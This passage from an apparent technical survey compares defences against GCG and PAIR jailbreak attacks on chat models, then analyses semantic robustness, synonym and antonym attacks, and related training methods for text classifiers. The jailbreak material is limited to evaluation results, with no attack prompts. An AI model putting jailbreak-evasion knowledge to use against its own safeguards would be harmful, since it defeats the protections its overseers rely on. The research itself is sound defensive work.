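| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
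| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Both methods sharply reduced the success of these two attacks on most models, and both reduced the win rate on all six. ER-CAT did not improve on CAT in both GCG robustness and win rate on any model. On Vicuna and Mistral, it kept much more usefulness than CAT but let slightly more attacks through. On the other four models, it stopped more GCG and PAIR attacks but kept less usefulness, with a difference of 16 points on Llama-3.1. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off, which fits the results for Vicuna and Llama-2 well but those for Llama-3.1 poorly.

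It is also unclear how much the singular-value penalty contributed. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain the gain in usefulness and the slight loss of robustness on Vicuna and Mistral. A run with the weight at 0.1 and no penalty would test this, but they report only penalty strengths from 0.2 to 1.0. Within that range, the strength had no consistent effect, which they attribute to how the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients. The penalty did narrow the spread of singular values, though Fu and Wang say the reduction may have been too small.

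Other training settings also mattered. CAT stops optimizing its losses once they pass certain thresholds. Loosening these thresholds raised the CAT-trained Vicuna's win rate from 23.6% to 36.7% without changing the perturbation set or the theory's prediction.

### What linear attention on regression tasks leaves out

A one-layer linear transformer has no softmax, no normalisation and none of the feed-forward layers that make up much of a real language model. Some results carry over to less simplified networks. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) finds that linear transformers and eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture are both vulnerable to attackers who alter examples in the prompt, and that adversarial training makes the GPT-2-style models considerably more robust. However, these models are trained on linear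 regression problems rather than text.

Regression also lacks much of what makes refusal difficult. A regression model predicts one number, and its error depends on how far that number is from the correct one, whereas many different replies from a chat model may be acceptable. An attacker in the regression setting tries to make the prediction wrong in either direction, but a jailbreak aims at a particular kind of harmful reply. Regression has no equivalent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the theory doesn't cover over-refusal.

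The regression model's largest omission for language is that it does not represent meaning. The query's correct value stays the same however the attacker moves the other examples, so the perturbation cannot cause an overinvariant error. Fu and colleagues connect the model to text by representing each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so replacing one token with another moves the input a distance of $\sqrt2$. Every pair of different tokens is then the same distance apart, so "good" is as far from "nice" as it is from "bad".

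## Semantic robustness: three predicted biases and their test on sentiment classifiers

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska concluded that the definition of robustness NLP researchers borrowed from image classification does not suit language, because distance between embeddings is a poor guide to meaning. They proposed semantic robustness instead, argued that the two kinds of robustness would bias a classifier differently, and compared them on networks that label film reviews as positive or negative. The experiments are small, and several results support the argument only weakly or contradict it.

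### Continuous, discrete and semantic robustness

All three definitions concern a classifier $f$ and a text $s$ with correct label $y$. Continuous robustness treats the text as the point $x$ that its embeddings form. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of ways to prove properties of neural networks, write the condition as

$$\forall x'\in B_p(x,\epsilon):\quad \arg\max_i f_i(x')=y,$$

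where $B_p(x,\epsilon)$ is the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ in the $\ell_p$ norm and $f_i$ is the score for label $i$.

Discrete robustness replaces the ball with a finite set of texts, formed by swapping words of $s$ for permitted substitutes. The classifier must give the same label to every text in the set.

Semantic robustness needs a rule, an oracle and a tolerance. The rule $R$ takes a text $s$ and a task $T$ and generates a set $S'$ of altered texts that contain some linguistic phenomenon, such as negation. The oracle $\Omega$ is an ideal judge, in practice a human reader, who has to accept both the original and the altered text. Let $p$ be the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test texts and $p'$ its accuracy on altered ones. For sentiment analysis, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call a classifier robust to the rule if, for every test text and the accepted texts generated from it,

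$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim S'}[\,p'\,]\;\ge\;p-\tau,\qquad \tau\ge 0.$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is the loss of accuracy the definition allows. The property is local when it concerns a single input and global when it holds for the rule applied to a whole test set.

If the rule negates "the movie was good", the correct label becomes negative, so keeping the original prediction lowers $p'$ and switching raises it. The definition also covers rules that preserve the label, since $p'$ counts correct predictions rather than unchanged ones.

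The condition on $p'$ is an average, whereas the two older definitions concern the worst case. A classifier could handle most negated reviews and still fail on every sentence of one particular form, which an attacker could exploit. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska write in their conclusion that semantic robustness gives "stronger guarantees" for complex linguistic phenomena, but in their abstract they claim only that it can improve performance. The weaker claim fits the definition better, because a high average does not guarantee that the classifier handles any particular sentence correctly.

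The definition also depends on the tolerance $\tau$. Every classifier satisfies it for some $\tau$, so $\tau$ has to be fixed before the test. Even then, a classifier can satisfy it by performing badly on the ordinary task. One that labels every input positive scores 0.5 on any balanced set, so $p' = p$ and the condition holds even at $\tau = 0$. It is therefore more useful to report $p$ and $p'$ separately, as the sentiment experiments do.

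La Malfa and Kwiatkowska sketch, but do not test, how the definition would extend to two other tasks. Natural language inference, which involves determining whether one sentence follows from another, is already a classification task, so the same comparison applies. For question answering, they suggest measuring how much less probability the model assigns to an answer when the question contains the phenomenon.

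### The networks and the test sentences

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained their classifiers on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences and phrases labeled positive or negative. They used four architectures, each with about 40,000 parameters. The fully connected network has separate weights for every word position. The convolutional network (CNN) slides a three-word window along the text. The LSTM processes the words in order and keeps a running summary, and the self-attention network lets each word's representation draw on the others. They padded or cut every text to 25 words and gave each word a 50-dimensional embedding. In most conditions they trained 20 networks and reported the mean accuracy and its standard deviation.

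The study covers shallow negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. A sentence with mixed sentiment contains both praise and criticism, but a human reader can still tell which prevails. The study describes sarcasm as setting up a premise and then violating it.

They wrote templates for each phenomenon. One negation template, "This … movie is not …", takes a genre in the first gap and an intensified negative adjective in the second. It produces "This thriller movie is not very bad", which is labeled positive. A mixed-sentiment template produces "A very boring plot for a very nice movie", also labeled positive.

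The templates save labelling work but have drawbacks. Sentences from the same template differ only in the words that fill the slots, so a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Some labels are open to dispute, because many readers would take "not very bad" as lukewarm rather than positive. The definition also calls for applying a rule to an original text, but the template sentences are not altered versions of reviews in the test set. Without pairs of original and altered reviews, the experiments can measure accuracy on sentences that contain negation, but not how often a network that classified a review correctly failed to change its answer when someone negated the review.

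The other test set consists of sentences written by people. It comes from *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019). They trained four kinds of classifier on six English datasets, which cover news, tweets, other short posts, and reviews of hotels, films and products. They kept the test sentences that all four classifiers got wrong, removed those with mistaken labels, and annotated the remaining 836 for linguistic phenomena, including negation (97 cases), mixed sentiment (185) and sarcasm or irony (58).

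Barnes and colleagues also found a likely reason why classifiers fail on negation. Among sentences with a negation, the negation did not affect the words that carry the sentiment in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the incorrectly classified ones. The distance between the negation and the sentiment word was similar in the two groups, at 2.5 and 2.7 words. They suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, which works as long as the negation doesn't affect the sentiment.

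These sentences have some drawbacks as a test of a two-label classifier. About 45% of the mixed cases are labelled neutral, a label SST-2 lacks, and removing those leaves only about a hundred. Sarcasm occurs mainly in negative sentences, so a classifier that leans towards "negative" will do well on it. There are also so few sentences that a one-point percentage difference between two classifiers amounts to about one sentence on negation and less than one on sarcasm.

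### Minimum cross-validation error

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare the two notions on three preferences that have long guided the design of learning algorithms. The first is a preference for rules that make few errors on held-out data. Cross-validation estimates this error rate by repeatedly setting part of the data aside.

They expect continuous robustness to work against this preference. To keep the prediction fixed around every word, IBP carries a margin through the network, and this margin may cover unrelated words. They argue that because language is full of edge cases, a thick margin leads the model to treat different sentences inconsistently. They do not predict the opposite for semantic robustness. A model that has learned a linguistic rule won't necessarily do better on ordinary reviews, since few of them may depend on that rule.

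Their measurements agree with both expectations. When they trained 30 fully connected networks with IBP at several radii, average accuracy on SST-2 clearly fell as robustness rose. Separately, they trained 30 networks on SST-2 alone and 30 on SST-2 with added negation sentences, then tested both groups on unseen negated sentences. The added sentences raised accuracy on negation from 0.492 to 0.549 but lowered ordinary test accuracy from 0.904 to 0.884.

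Both changes are many times larger than chance variation among 30 networks would produce. The networks make about a fifth more errors on ordinary reviews, which also narrows the gap between $p$ and $p'$ that the definition measures. That gap shrank from 0.412 to 0.335, and about a quarter of the reduction came from these extra errors.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska write elsewhere that semantic robustness does not seem to worsen the trade-off with accuracy, but in this comparison both kinds of robust training reduced ordinary accuracy on SST-2. Cross-validation error therefore does not distinguish them as one might expect from the argument. They differ here in whether the loss of accuracy came with any improvement on negation.

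### Minimum description length

Among rules that fit the data, a learner may prefer the one with the shortest description. For neural networks, researchers often use small weights or a smooth response to the input as a stand-in for simplicity.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska predict that continuous robustness favours simple models. IBP adds noise in every direction of the embedding space, and training against this noise smooths the network's hidden activations. In their experiment, fully connected networks trained with IBP had smaller parameter norms, which they take as a sign of arguably lower complexity. They make no firm prediction for semantic robustness, saying only that semantically robust models are not necessarily smoother than standard ones.

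Smaller weights under IBP don't necessarily reflect a preference for simplicity, because shrinking the weights also tightens the interval bounds. The weight norm is also an unreliable measure of smoothness. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the norm but not the predictions.

In its usual form, minimum description length adds the length of the model's description to the length of the data's description given the model, and each wrong prediction increases the second length. IBP-trained networks had smaller weights but made more errors, so their total could be shorter or longer.

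The evidence on semantic robustness is harder to interpret. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska report weight norms of 0.0017 ± 0.0019 for the 30 standard networks and 0.0064 ± 0.0032 for the 30 trained on negation, and they call this very little difference. The second figure is nearly four times the first. With 30 networks in each group, the gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. It may still be too small to matter, but this is hard to judge because the scale of the measure is unclear. If 0.0017 were the ordinary Euclidean norm of 40,000 weights, a typical weight would be below 0.00001, which is implausible for a trained classifier, so the figure is presumably some kind of average. Taken at face value, negation training seems to have made the weights larger, the opposite of what IBP did. That would be more interesting than no difference, but establishing it would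 require directly measuring how fast the output changes near each text.

### Nearest neighbours

The third bias is toward giving nearby inputs the same label. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this explicitly by copying the label of the closest training examples.

Continuous robustness builds this preference into the objective by requiring the prediction to stay the same throughout the ball. The ball treats every dimension of the embedding as equally important, although a small step in one direction may separate two senses of a word and a step in another may leave the meaning unchanged. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska hypothesize that forcing invariance in all directions makes the embedding less useful for tasks that depend on fine distinctions, such as deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, and they suspect that this is why robust training harms NLP models. Semantic robustness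 should instead make a model stable under the changes a linguistic rule generates, wherever those lie in the embedding space.

They did not measure any of this. A test would have to check whether robustly trained networks give the same label to nearby words with opposite meanings more often than standard networks do, and whether such mistakes account for the lost accuracy.

It is also doubtful that their IBP experiments bear on the hypothesis, because the radii were so small. They were 0.001 and 0.01 in each coordinate, while the embedding has a diameter of about 3.17. In 50 dimensions, even the corners of the larger box are only about 0.07 from the word in Euclidean distance. A box that small probably contains no other word, in which case training never required the network to treat two different words alike. IBP could still have smoothed the network well beyond the box. If it damaged what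 the networks learned about language, the cause may have been this general smoothing or the looseness of the interval bounds, rather than the grouping of neighbours.

### Linguistic tests of networks trained with IBP

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compared 20 networks given standard training with 20 trained with IBP at each radius. They used fully connected networks and CNNs, the only two of their four architectures that their IBP method supports. The table gives mean accuracy after standard training, IBP with $\epsilon=0.001$ and IBP with $\epsilon=0.01$, in that order. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal collected the human-written sentences.

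| Phenomenon and network | Templates | Human-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 0.403 / 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.630 / 0.646 / 0.615 |
| Negation, CNN | 0.375 / 0.495 / 0.472 | 0.455 / 0.508 / 0.432 |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 0.471 / 0.292 / 0.282 | 0.698 / 0.721 / 0.707 |
| Mixed sentiment, CNN | 0.476 / 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.551 / 0.459 / 0.551 |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 0.514 / 0.433 / 0.441 | 0.713 / 0.558 / 0.522 |
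| Sarcasm, CNN | 0.480 / 0.635 / 0.165 | 0.307 / 0.578 / 0.159 |

They conclude that the IBP-trained networks did about as well as the standard ones, or worse, on every phenomenon. The claim that IBP does not bring semantic robustness is sound, since no IBP-trained network averaged above 0.73 on any of these tests, and most averages on the templates were below 0.5. The claim that IBP reduces semantic robustness has much less support, because the two sets of sentences often give conflicting results.

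The table has twelve comparisons between IBP and standard training on both sets. In six, accuracy rose on one set and fell on the other. In five, it moved the same way on both, and four of these concern sarcasm. In the last, for CNNs on mixed sentiment, the standard networks and those at $\epsilon=0.01$ have the same mean and standard deviation to four decimal places. This may be a copying error, because two separate groups of 20 networks are unlikely to agree so closely.

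The template and human-written results differ most for fully connected networks on mixed sentiment. With the smaller radius, these networks' accuracy fell from 0.471 to 0.292 on the templates but rose from 0.698 to 0.721 on the human-written sentences. The fall is far larger than the variation between networks, while the rise amounts to about two sentences if only the hundred or so non-neutral ones counted. IBP therefore clearly changed how these networks handled the templates, but it is unclear whether it changed how they handle mixed sentiment in general, since their accuracy did not fall on the human-written sentences.

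The CNNs' results on negation go against the main finding. On the templates, IBP raised their accuracy from 0.375 to 0.495 at the smaller radius and to 0.472 at the larger one, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska mark both gains as statistically significant. On the human-written sentences, accuracy rose at the smaller radius, but by an amount within the variation between networks, and fell slightly at the larger one.

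One possible explanation is that the networks handled negation better. Another is that IBP made them respond less to individual words. A classifier that relies only on the adjective gets the negation templates wrong because it labels "not very bad" as negative. If training weakens its response to adjectives without teaching it anything about "not", its accuracy rises from below one half towards one half. Both results stopped around one half, which fits the second explanation, but only a test on paired sentences such as "very bad" and "not very bad" could distinguish the two.

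The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere in the paper standard CNNs score 0.403 on the same negation templates, not 0.375. That difference is several times what chance variation across 20 random starts would explain, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

On sarcasm, IBP lowered the accuracy of fully connected networks on both sets at both radii. This is the most consistent evidence of harm, but the labels make it harder to interpret. Both sarcasm templates that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska print are labelled negative, as are most of the sarcastic sentences from Barnes and colleagues. If the full sets are similarly one-sided, accuracy mostly measures how readily a network answers "negative". The CNN results seem to fit this pattern. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the CNNs' accuracy on the templates averaged 0.635 with a standard deviation of 0.396, so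 the 20 networks must have scattered across most of the range from 0 to 1, as would happen if many of them gave nearly every sentence the same answer.

### Adding examples of each phenomenon

To train for semantic robustness, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska augmented SST-2 with human-written sentences that contain the phenomenon. They then tested the networks on the templates, which is a fairly demanding check because the networks could not succeed by memorising the wording of the added sentences. The table gives mean accuracy before and after augmentation, with an asterisk where they report a significant difference.

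| Network | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.403 → 0.406 | 0.471 → 0.491 | 0.514 → 0.530 |
| CNN | 0.403 → 0.425 | 0.499 → 0.527 | 0.468 → 0.468 |
| LSTM | 0.477 → 0.639* | 0.511 → 0.636* | 0.558 → 0.481* |
| Self-attention | 0.479 → 0.595* | 0.549 → 0.562 | 0.524 → 0.624* |

Before augmentation, all four architectures had an accuracy of about 0.90 on the ordinary reviews in SST-2, but none scored above 0.56 on any set of templates testing these constructions.

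The same added sentences improved LSTMs by 16 points on negation and self-attention networks by 12, but barely changed fully connected networks. A likely reason is that a fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about "not" as the fifth word doesn't carry over to "not" as the eighth. The other architectures apply the same weights wherever the word occurs. The training data narrowed down the acceptable rules, but whether a network of this size learned one that worked on new sentences depended on its architecture.

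LSTMs, however, did worse on sarcasm after augmentation, falling from 0.558 to 0.481. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that sarcasm is harder to learn than the other phenomena. It often depends on what the reader already expects, which a few dozen sentences can hardly teach, whereas negation has a regular effect on meaning that a network can learn from examples.

The gains also depended heavily on how often the added sentences were repeated. SST-2 has about 112,000 training texts, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska repeated the added sentences to balance the two. No architecture improved with a repetition factor of 500. LSTMs and self-attention networks improved with a factor of 750, but at 1,000 or more the networks were no better than after standard training. They estimate that a rule supplies 500 to 1,000 samples, so a factor of 750 added between 375,000 and 750,000 texts, at least three times as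 many as SST-2 contains.

The effect is fragile, since it appears with 750 added sentences but not with 500 or 1,000. The human-written set has fewer than a hundred sentences annotated for negation, so most of the additions were probably copies, which a network could fit without learning a general rule. If the same templates also guided the choice of 750, the reported gains are somewhat inflated. The comparison shows that augmentation can help small networks with negation, but it is weak evidence of how large or reliable the benefit would be elsewhere.

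Barnes and colleagues found a similar split between negation and irony without any robustness method. They fine-tuned one copy of BERT on 8,544 labelled sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, and another on the treebank's 155,019 labelled phrases, which include direct examples of how "not good" differs from "good". On the 836 hard sentences, training on phrases instead of sentences raised BERT's accuracy from 23.9% to 38.6% on negation but lowered it from 20.8% to 18.8% on irony. Part of the overall gain comes from how they chose the hard sentences. They chose the 361 that came from the treebank partly because the BERT trained on sentences had misclassified them, so that model scored zero on these, and any other version would probably have got some right. This selection effect cannot explain why accuracy rose on negation but not on irony.

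### BERT without robust training

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 without robust training, and it scored higher on negation than any other model. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 0.90, about the same as that of the small networks. On the templates, it scored 0.79 on negation, 0.70 on mixed sentiment and about 0.85 on sarcasm, compared with 0.64, 0.64 and 0.62 for the best augmented network.

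They attribute the difference to pre-training. To separate its effect from that of model size, they trained a very deep LSTM on SST-2 without pre-training. The LSTM also reached 0.90 on ordinary reviews, but scored only 0.58 on negation, 0.67 on mixed sentiment and 0.70 on sarcasm. They suspect that pre-training matters much more than depth or attention, though they say the comparison is not conclusive. An LSTM differs from BERT in more than its training data, and both results come from single models because fine-tuning BERT 20 times would have taken too much compute.

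The human-written sentences support this explanation only for negation. On them, BERT scored 0.86 on negation, 0.60 on mixed sentiment and 0.71 on sarcasm. The small fully connected networks, which have three layers and no pre-training, scored 0.63, 0.70 and 0.71 after standard training. They therefore scored higher than BERT on mixed sentiment and matched it on sarcasm. Either BERT's advantage on these two phenomena is specific to the templates, or the human-written sentences are too few and too one-sided to show it.

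BERT scores 0.86 on negation, even though Barnes and colleagues chose these sentences because BERT and other models had got them wrong. The change of labels probably explains part of this. Barnes and colleagues used five grades of sentiment for the film reviews, so a model that labelled a strongly positive sentence as merely positive made an error. With only two labels, the same answer is correct, so the sentences are much easier for the classifiers in this comparison than one would expect from how they were chosen.

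La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also built classifiers on BERT's representations at five depths. Those using deeper representations were more accurate on SST-2 and slightly better on negation, but depth had no clear relation to performance on mixed sentiment or sarcasm. No single layer was best for negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm together.

Pre-training thus appears to have had a larger effect on negation than either robustness objective. But the experiments do not include a BERT trained with IBP or with added negation sentences, so the effect of either objective on a model that already handles negation fairly well is untested. IBP can do little further damage to a small network's handling of negation when its accuracy is already near chance.

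### Later work

Researchers have taken up the criticism of distance-based robustness more readily than the experiments on bias. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's case studies include the finding that IBP-trained models lack semantic robustness, but Kwiatkowska is an author of both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. La Malfa's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On robustness for natural language processing* (2023), which Kwiatkowska supervised, covers robustness in language processing more broadly. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022), also from their group, examines the linguistic structure inside networks rather than the decisions of classifiers.

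In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) observe that smaller balls around a sentence's embedding are easier to verify but generalise less well to other sentences. They instead alter a sentence in ways that should keep its meaning and build a region of the embedding space from the results. During training, a gradient search looks for the worst point in that region instead of in a ball. They also consider whether ordinary balls would bring the same benefit, which would mean that the gain comes from adversarial examples in general and not from the region's shape. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiments have no comparable control, because IBP and augmentation differ in both the training method and the data.

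Casadio and colleagues use the term "semantically robust training" in a narrow sense. Their method searches a region for points that raise the loss for a fixed label, so the model must give the same answer throughout the region. A region built from paraphrases of "the movie was good" can exclude "the movie was bad", which a large ball might include, but training on that region does not teach the model to change its answer when someone adds "not".

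## Synonym and antonym tests on robustly trained encoders

If a model keeps its answer across too wide a range of changes, it will also keep it when the correct answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues made this precise for any measure of distance between inputs. They call a distance aligned with the correct labels if, from any starting input, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different one. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, some input with the same label lies at least that far away. A model that keeps the correct answer for $x$ up to $\epsilon^*(x)$ or beyond therefore mislabels the nearest input with a different label. With a smaller radius, the training objective does not prevent the model from mislabeling the more distant input with the same label.

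A model that judges entailment should decide that "the guests arrived early" follows from "all the guests arrived early". Changing one word, to "the guests arrived late", produces a contradiction, while changing two, to "the visitors came early", preserves the entailment. If distance is the number of changed words, a model that keeps its answer under every change of up to two words must get "the guests arrived late" wrong. If the model isn't required to keep its answer under any change, it may fail on "the visitors came early".

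An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any input, because the closest example would always have the correct label.

The argument does not imply that synonym methods must make this error if their lists exclude words such as "late". An increase in antonym errors after synonym training could therefore mean that the lists contain words that change the label, or that a model trained to ignore the listed swaps also learns to ignore others.

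Tramèr and colleagues found this second effect in images of handwritten digits. They altered digits until human judges read a different number, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard model gave the new label for 33% of these images, while a model adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 gave it for none, though each figure is based on only about 20 images. Models trained against changes of up to 0.2 also did worse than the standard one, even though the test changes were larger than any in their training. The effect also appeared in a model with certified robustness. It was proven to be at least 87% accurate against the original labels under changes of up to 0.4, but it agreed with the judges on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within that limit.

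### Both errors under standard training

Language models miss many label-changing edits even without robustness training. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested models that answer technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They scored how well the technical verbs and nouns in each reply matched those in a human reply. On the original messages, one model scored 5.94 out of 100 for verbs and 3.52 for nouns. When another network paraphrased the messages, the scores fell to 4.25 and 2.48, so the model was oversensitive to changes in wording. When Niu and Bansal instead negated the first verb of each utterance, the scores were 6.06 and 3.42, not significantly different from the originals. The replies still fitted the original messages, even though the negation had changed what the messages meant.

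In another of their tasks, two programs exchange messages to find the one entry their databases share. The programs succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% when random words replaced everything except the names of database entries. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues used edits based on parts of speech and named entities to look for overinvariant errors in reading-comprehension models.

Niu and Bansal also trained against these errors. For an original message $s$, an altered message $a$ and the human reply $t$ to the original, they added the loss

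$$\max\big(0,\;M+\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid s)\big),$$

which is zero once the reply is sufficiently more likely after the original message than after the altered one. The loss discourages the old reply without specifying a correct new one. With negated messages, it lowered the scores on such messages to 5.01 and 3.12, as intended, and left those on ordinary messages about the same. Niu and Bansal tested each trained model only on the kind of edit it had trained on, however, so their results don't show whether training on paraphrases makes a model worse at negation.

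### Random and gradient-guided synonym training

Chen and colleagues tested for this trade-off on BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders that turn text into vectors a classifier can use. They compared standard training with Ye and colleagues' SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms, and Yoo and Qi's A2T, which uses gradients to guide the replacement. Their main tasks were MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and QQP, a set of question pairs that may be duplicates. They also tested SAFER on SNLI, another inference set, and MRPC, a set of possible paraphrases.

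Their synonym attack replaces as many words as necessary, starting with those that most influence the prediction, and succeeds if the prediction changes. The antonym attack replaces one word with an antonym from WordNet, a database of word senses and their relations, and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. It is used only on pairs whose label is likely to change when a word is replaced with its antonym. On MNLI, these are pairs in which one sentence entails or contradicts the other, and on QQP they are duplicates. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent, with the antonym attack first.

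| Model and task | Standard training | A2T | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 57.5 / 36.6 | 56.5 / 21.7 | 63.3 / 10.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 55.9 / 30.9 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 67.2 / 10.0 |
| BERT, QQP | 44.9 / 21.2 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 50.1 / 4.8 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 40.5 / 18.9 | 42.4 / 13.0 | 46.1 / 4.9 |
| BERT, SNLI | 69.9 / 27.5 | – | 72.1 / 4.2 |
| BERT, MRPC | 67.8 / 8.2 | – | 77.2 / 3.2 |

SAFER lowered the synonym rate and raised the antonym rate in all six comparisons. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs for each, and on MNLI and QQP the increases in the antonym rate are several times larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly reflects these changes, falling by 1.6 points for RoBERTa on MNLI and by less than one point, or not at all, elsewhere.

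One possible reason is that SAFER leads the model to rely more on how many words the two sentences share. Pairs with many words in common tend to be entailments or duplicates, and swapping one word barely changes the overlap, so a model that relied on it would resist synonym attacks and miss antonyms. Chen and colleagues did not test this. The rise in the antonym rate is hard to predict from the fall in the synonym rate. On SNLI, a 23-point fall in the synonym rate came with a 2-point rise in the antonym rate, whereas on MRPC a 5-point fall came with a 9-point rise.

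The antonym rates probably overstate the number of real errors, because an attack counts as a success whenever the model keeps its answer, even if the correct label has not changed, as in the earlier example about the weather. Some of the rise under SAFER could therefore come from cases where the model was right to keep its answer, and human labels for the edited pairs would show how much.

A2T does not show the same trade-off. It cut the synonym rate by 6 to 15 points, but on MNLI the antonym rate fell by only one point for BERT and rose by one for RoBERTa. On QQP, the antonym rate fell by almost nine points for BERT and rose by two for RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues do not report variation for A2T, so these figures apparently come from single runs, and the small differences may be due to chance. They write that both SAFER and A2T leave models more vulnerable to antonyms, but for A2T this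 holds consistently only in comparison with their own method, not with standard training.

Batch size also affected the trade-off. When Chen and colleagues trained with SAFER in smaller batches, the synonym rate fell further and the antonym rate rose further. They suggest that the model overfits the synonym examples. Smaller batches also mean more updates for the same number of passes through the data, which could have the same effect.

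Chen and colleagues also repeated the SAFER experiment with an attack that adds or removes a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". Negation errors rose with synonym robustness on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI, where antonym errors had clearly risen. Synonym training thus did not make the MNLI models ignore every change of meaning. This may be because replacing one content word with another resembles the training perturbations more than adding "not" does, but that would not explain the QQP result.

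### Training on antonyms as well

Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, adds a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of texts together in the model's internal representation and pushes others apart. Each training example $x$ gets a version $x_s$ with random synonym swaps and a version $x_a$ with an antonym swap. If $d$ is the distance between two representations, the pairwise form of the objective is

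$$L(x,y)+\alpha\,d(x,x_s)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_a)\big),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss. The triplet form compares the two distances directly:

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big).$$

The distance is based on cosine similarity and ranges from 0 to 1, and the margin $m$ that worked best was 1. With that margin, the triplet term reaches zero only if the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible. The term can fall a long way even as the synonym version moves further from the original. For example, if the synonym and antonym versions start at distances of 0.1 and 0.2, the term is 0.9. If training moves them to 0.2 and 0.9, the term drops to 0.3, although the synonym version is now twice as far away.

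On MNLI, the triplet form reduced BERT's antonym rate from 57.5% to 34.3% and its synonym rate from 36.6% to 25.7%. On QQP, the antonym rate fell from 44.9% to 16.2% and the synonym rate from 21.2% to 15.7%. RoBERTa's antonym rates fell by similar amounts, but its synonym rates fell by only two to three points. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed within about half a point of standard training in all four cases.

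BAT therefore improved on standard training for both kinds of edit, but for BERT its gain in synonym robustness was less than half of SAFER's. Chen and colleagues also varied the weights in the pairwise loss on MNLI. A larger $\alpha$, which pulls synonym versions closer, increased antonym errors, and a larger $\beta$, which pushes antonym versions away, slightly increased synonym errors. This is more direct evidence for a trade-off than the comparison with SAFER, because SAFER also trained for 15 passes through the data and BAT for only two or three.

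BAT trains the model to represent a text and its antonym version differently, but neither contrastive term uses the antonym version's correct label. The antonym attack also fails whenever the prediction changes, even to a wrong label. With two labels, as on QQP, any change is correct if the true label has flipped. MNLI has three labels, so a model could move from "entailment" to "contradiction" when the right answer is "neutral" and still count as robust. The training and test antonyms come from the same kind of substitution, so the results don't show whether BAT helps with negation or other changes of meaning.

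### Nearby sentences outside the test set

SAFER's synonym rates measure robustness around the test examples. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) test whether that robustness extends to similar sentences. They use a language model to replace up to six words in a film review with others that fit the context, even if the meaning changes. They then swap one word of the new sentence for a listed synonym, such as "film" for "movie", and check whether the prediction changes.

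Zhang and colleagues applied this method to small sentiment classifiers that had been given certified training against the same list of synonyms. On the original reviews, certified training had reduced the success rate of a standard synonym attack from 62% to 23% for a CNN and from 73% to 56% for a three-layer transformer. For about 96% of the reviews, they still found a nearby sentence with an unstable prediction on both networks, compared with 98% or more after standard training. These sentences were an average of 1.3 word replacements away from the original reviews.

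The search needs to find only one unstable sentence, so the predictions may still be stable for most nearby sentences. Any classifier that separates positive from negative reviews has a boundary between them, and close to it even a tiny difference between "film" and "movie" can change the prediction. Some of the changes may also be justified. In a sample of 100 unstable sentences, human judges gave the same sentiment before and after the swap in 71% of cases, compared with 85% for the original reviews. The label of one such sentence changed when "unhealthy" replaced "bad" in "a bad high school production of musicals".

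### Whether synonym attacks preserve meaning

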